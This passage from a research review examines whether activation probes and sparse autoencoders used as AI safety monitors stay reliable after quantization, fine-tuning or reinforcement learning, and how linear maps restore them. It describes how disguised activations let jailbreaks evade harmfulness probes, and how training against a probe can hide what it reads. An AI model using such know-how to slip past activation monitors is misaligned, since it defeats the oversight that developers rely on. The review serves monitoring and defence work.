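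Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. Duan fitted probes for four properties to six layers of two chat models, then applied twelve updates. Some updates quantized the models, storing their weights with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 cases after quantization. It fell that much in 43% of cases after LoRA, and in 54% when the LoRA training started from a quantized model.

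The losses also depended on what the probe was looking for. These figures cover all twelve updates.

| Property | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Cases where AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes conversation | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Private information | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
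| Request that a model should refuse | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem. Duan's probes for requests that a model should refuse also used XSTest, and they were by far the most stable of Duan's probes. Tsatsos picked the layer where the two classes were easiest to separate and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan read a single token at six fixed layers. The choice of probe and dataset can therefore make the same kind of update look harmless or damaging.

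A probe may also keep working after an update because it relies partly on the prompt's wording, which the update doesn't change. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20.

A monitor can become less useful even when its AUC hardly changes. Suppose every harmless request scores 2, every harmful one scores 3, and the threshold is 2.5. If fine-tuning adds 1 to all scores, the AUC is still perfect, but every request raises an alarm. In practice, the median AUC of Duan's high-stakes probes barely moved, while their recall at 1% false alarms fell by nearly 12 points. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

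### Most of the loss is a linear shift

When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also found a repair that needed no labels, which was to run the same text through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and give the mapped activations to the old probe. This is the direct matching used in stitching. In a follow-up test, it repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if the probe regained half its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70.

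Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same pattern in small models that were still training. Probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 more training steps, and a linear map plus a shift restored it in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the drop, so the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them had changed too.

Ordinary training therefore seems to change how the network represents these properties mostly in ways a linear map can undo. Neither study found a recoding like the earlier XOR example, on which even a refitted linear probe fails.

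Some information also survives training that stops a model from expressing it. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) fitted probes to base models' answers about topics that the chat versions refuse to discuss. For many attributes, the probes also predicted what the chat versions said when jailbroken.

### SAEs after fine-tuning

Developers already reuse SAEs from one stage of training at later stages. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then used it on versions of the model that had been trained further.

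Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model also works on the chat model. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. On Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. Transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B.

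An SAE can reconstruct two models' activations well even when different features are active in each. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs trained on six base models to their chat versions. Switching from pretraining documents to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added only 2–3%. But on tokens where the base and chat models' activations had clearly diverged, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same.

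The difference was especially large for refusal. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful instructions in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, then did the same for the chat version. Only five features were on both lists. A monitor that tracked only the base model's 64 features would therefore miss 59 of the chat model's 64, even though the SAE still works.

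Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had a milder effect in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). The share of variance that a fixed SAE left unexplained rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. The overlap between the features active before and after training (features in both sets, divided by features in either) was 0.716. The largest change in any feature was more than four times as large at layer 27 as at layer 6. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning a model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features.

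### What a silent alarm implies about representational freedom

Attackers can damage monitors far more than ordinary updates do. Bailey and colleagues showed that deliberately disguised activations can evade latent monitors, including probes and anomaly detectors. Disguising the activations cut the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%, while 90% of jailbreaks still succeeded. Some probe designs were more resistant. Evading the monitors also made the model worse at writing SQL queries.

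A jailbreak can still succeed after the model's behavior has changed, because success only requires an answer that is harmful enough. Two successful answers match, at best, on that one coarse label, and can differ in their wording, their detail and the probability of every token. Such results therefore don't establish the malleability view, which holds that behavior barely constrains activations.

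Jailbreaks also test only how freely a single network's activations can vary across inputs. Even if a jailbreak gets past a probe, a second network that gives the same answers to the same prompts might still need nearly the same activations as the first.

Lost recall also doesn't measure how far the activations moved, because a linear probe reads only one direction. Suppose its weight vector has length 1 and a harmful request scores 0.5 above the threshold. Moving the activation vector by slightly more than 0.5 in the direction opposite to the weight vector makes the probe miss the request, even if the activation vector has length 100. Recall can therefore fall from 100% to 0% while the layer's similarity matrix hardly changes. Tsatsos's results show the reverse, a turn of up to 35° with almost no loss of recall.

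Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it is usually meant to change behavior too. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions in Duan's study directly retrained how the model handles private information, which may be one reason the privacy probes failed so often. Quantization comes closer to keeping behavior fixed, and it barely affected the probes. But a quantized network has almost the same weights as the original, so testing one can't show how different a network with the same behavior could be.

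This evidence therefore only loosely bounds how much a network's activations can change while its behavior stays fixed. It is stronger evidence about the reliability of monitors that read activations, because a monitor fails whether the activations shifted along with the behavior or on their own.

### What developers can do

After any fine-tuning, developers should assume a probe is out of date until they have tested it on the new model. If it has lost accuracy, they can first try a map fitted on unlabeled text, then retrain the probe on labeled examples if that isn't enough. They also need to reset the threshold and check it on the kind of traffic the monitor will face. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of harmful OR-Bench prompts on the same base models.

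Testing the probe itself is safer than relying on how well the old and new activations match. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between language models using unlabeled text and found that better alignment of the activations did not mean better transfer.

A map also lets developers avoid retraining an SAE from scratch, which produces many features that differ from the old ones and need to be interpreted. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used a linear map plus a shift to transfer an SAE's weights between models of different sizes. Developers would still have to check which features matter in the new model, as the refusal example shows.

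Refitting matters even more if the probe's score is part of the training objective, because training can then lower the score by moving activations along the one direction the probe reads, while the property remains readable in other directions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes kept fixed during such training with probes updated or retrained after each change to the model.

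Reading several layers helped Anthropic's probe, and it avoids relying on a single depth. Features drifted most near the output in the reinforcement learning study, while Duan's most damaging updates hurt probes most in the middle layers. But reading several layers doesn't replace refitting, because a single rotation of the residual stream changes all of them.

Combining a probe with a text-based monitor gives more independent protection than combining two text-based monitors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores correlated with each other. In the Gemini study, using a probe and passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, although the uncertainty was large. A text-based monitor doesn't read the model's activations, so a shift in them can't make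 it fail unless the text changes too.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe misses 57% of high-stakes conversations and leaves 99% of the others unflagged. The odds that an unflagged conversation is high-stakes are therefore 0.57/0.99, or about 0.58, times the original odds. If 10 in 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, so are about 6 in 10,000 of the unflagged ones. This assumes the probe still works as well as it did when it was tested. Developers can check this by regularly running known harmful examples through the current model and counting how many the probe flags.
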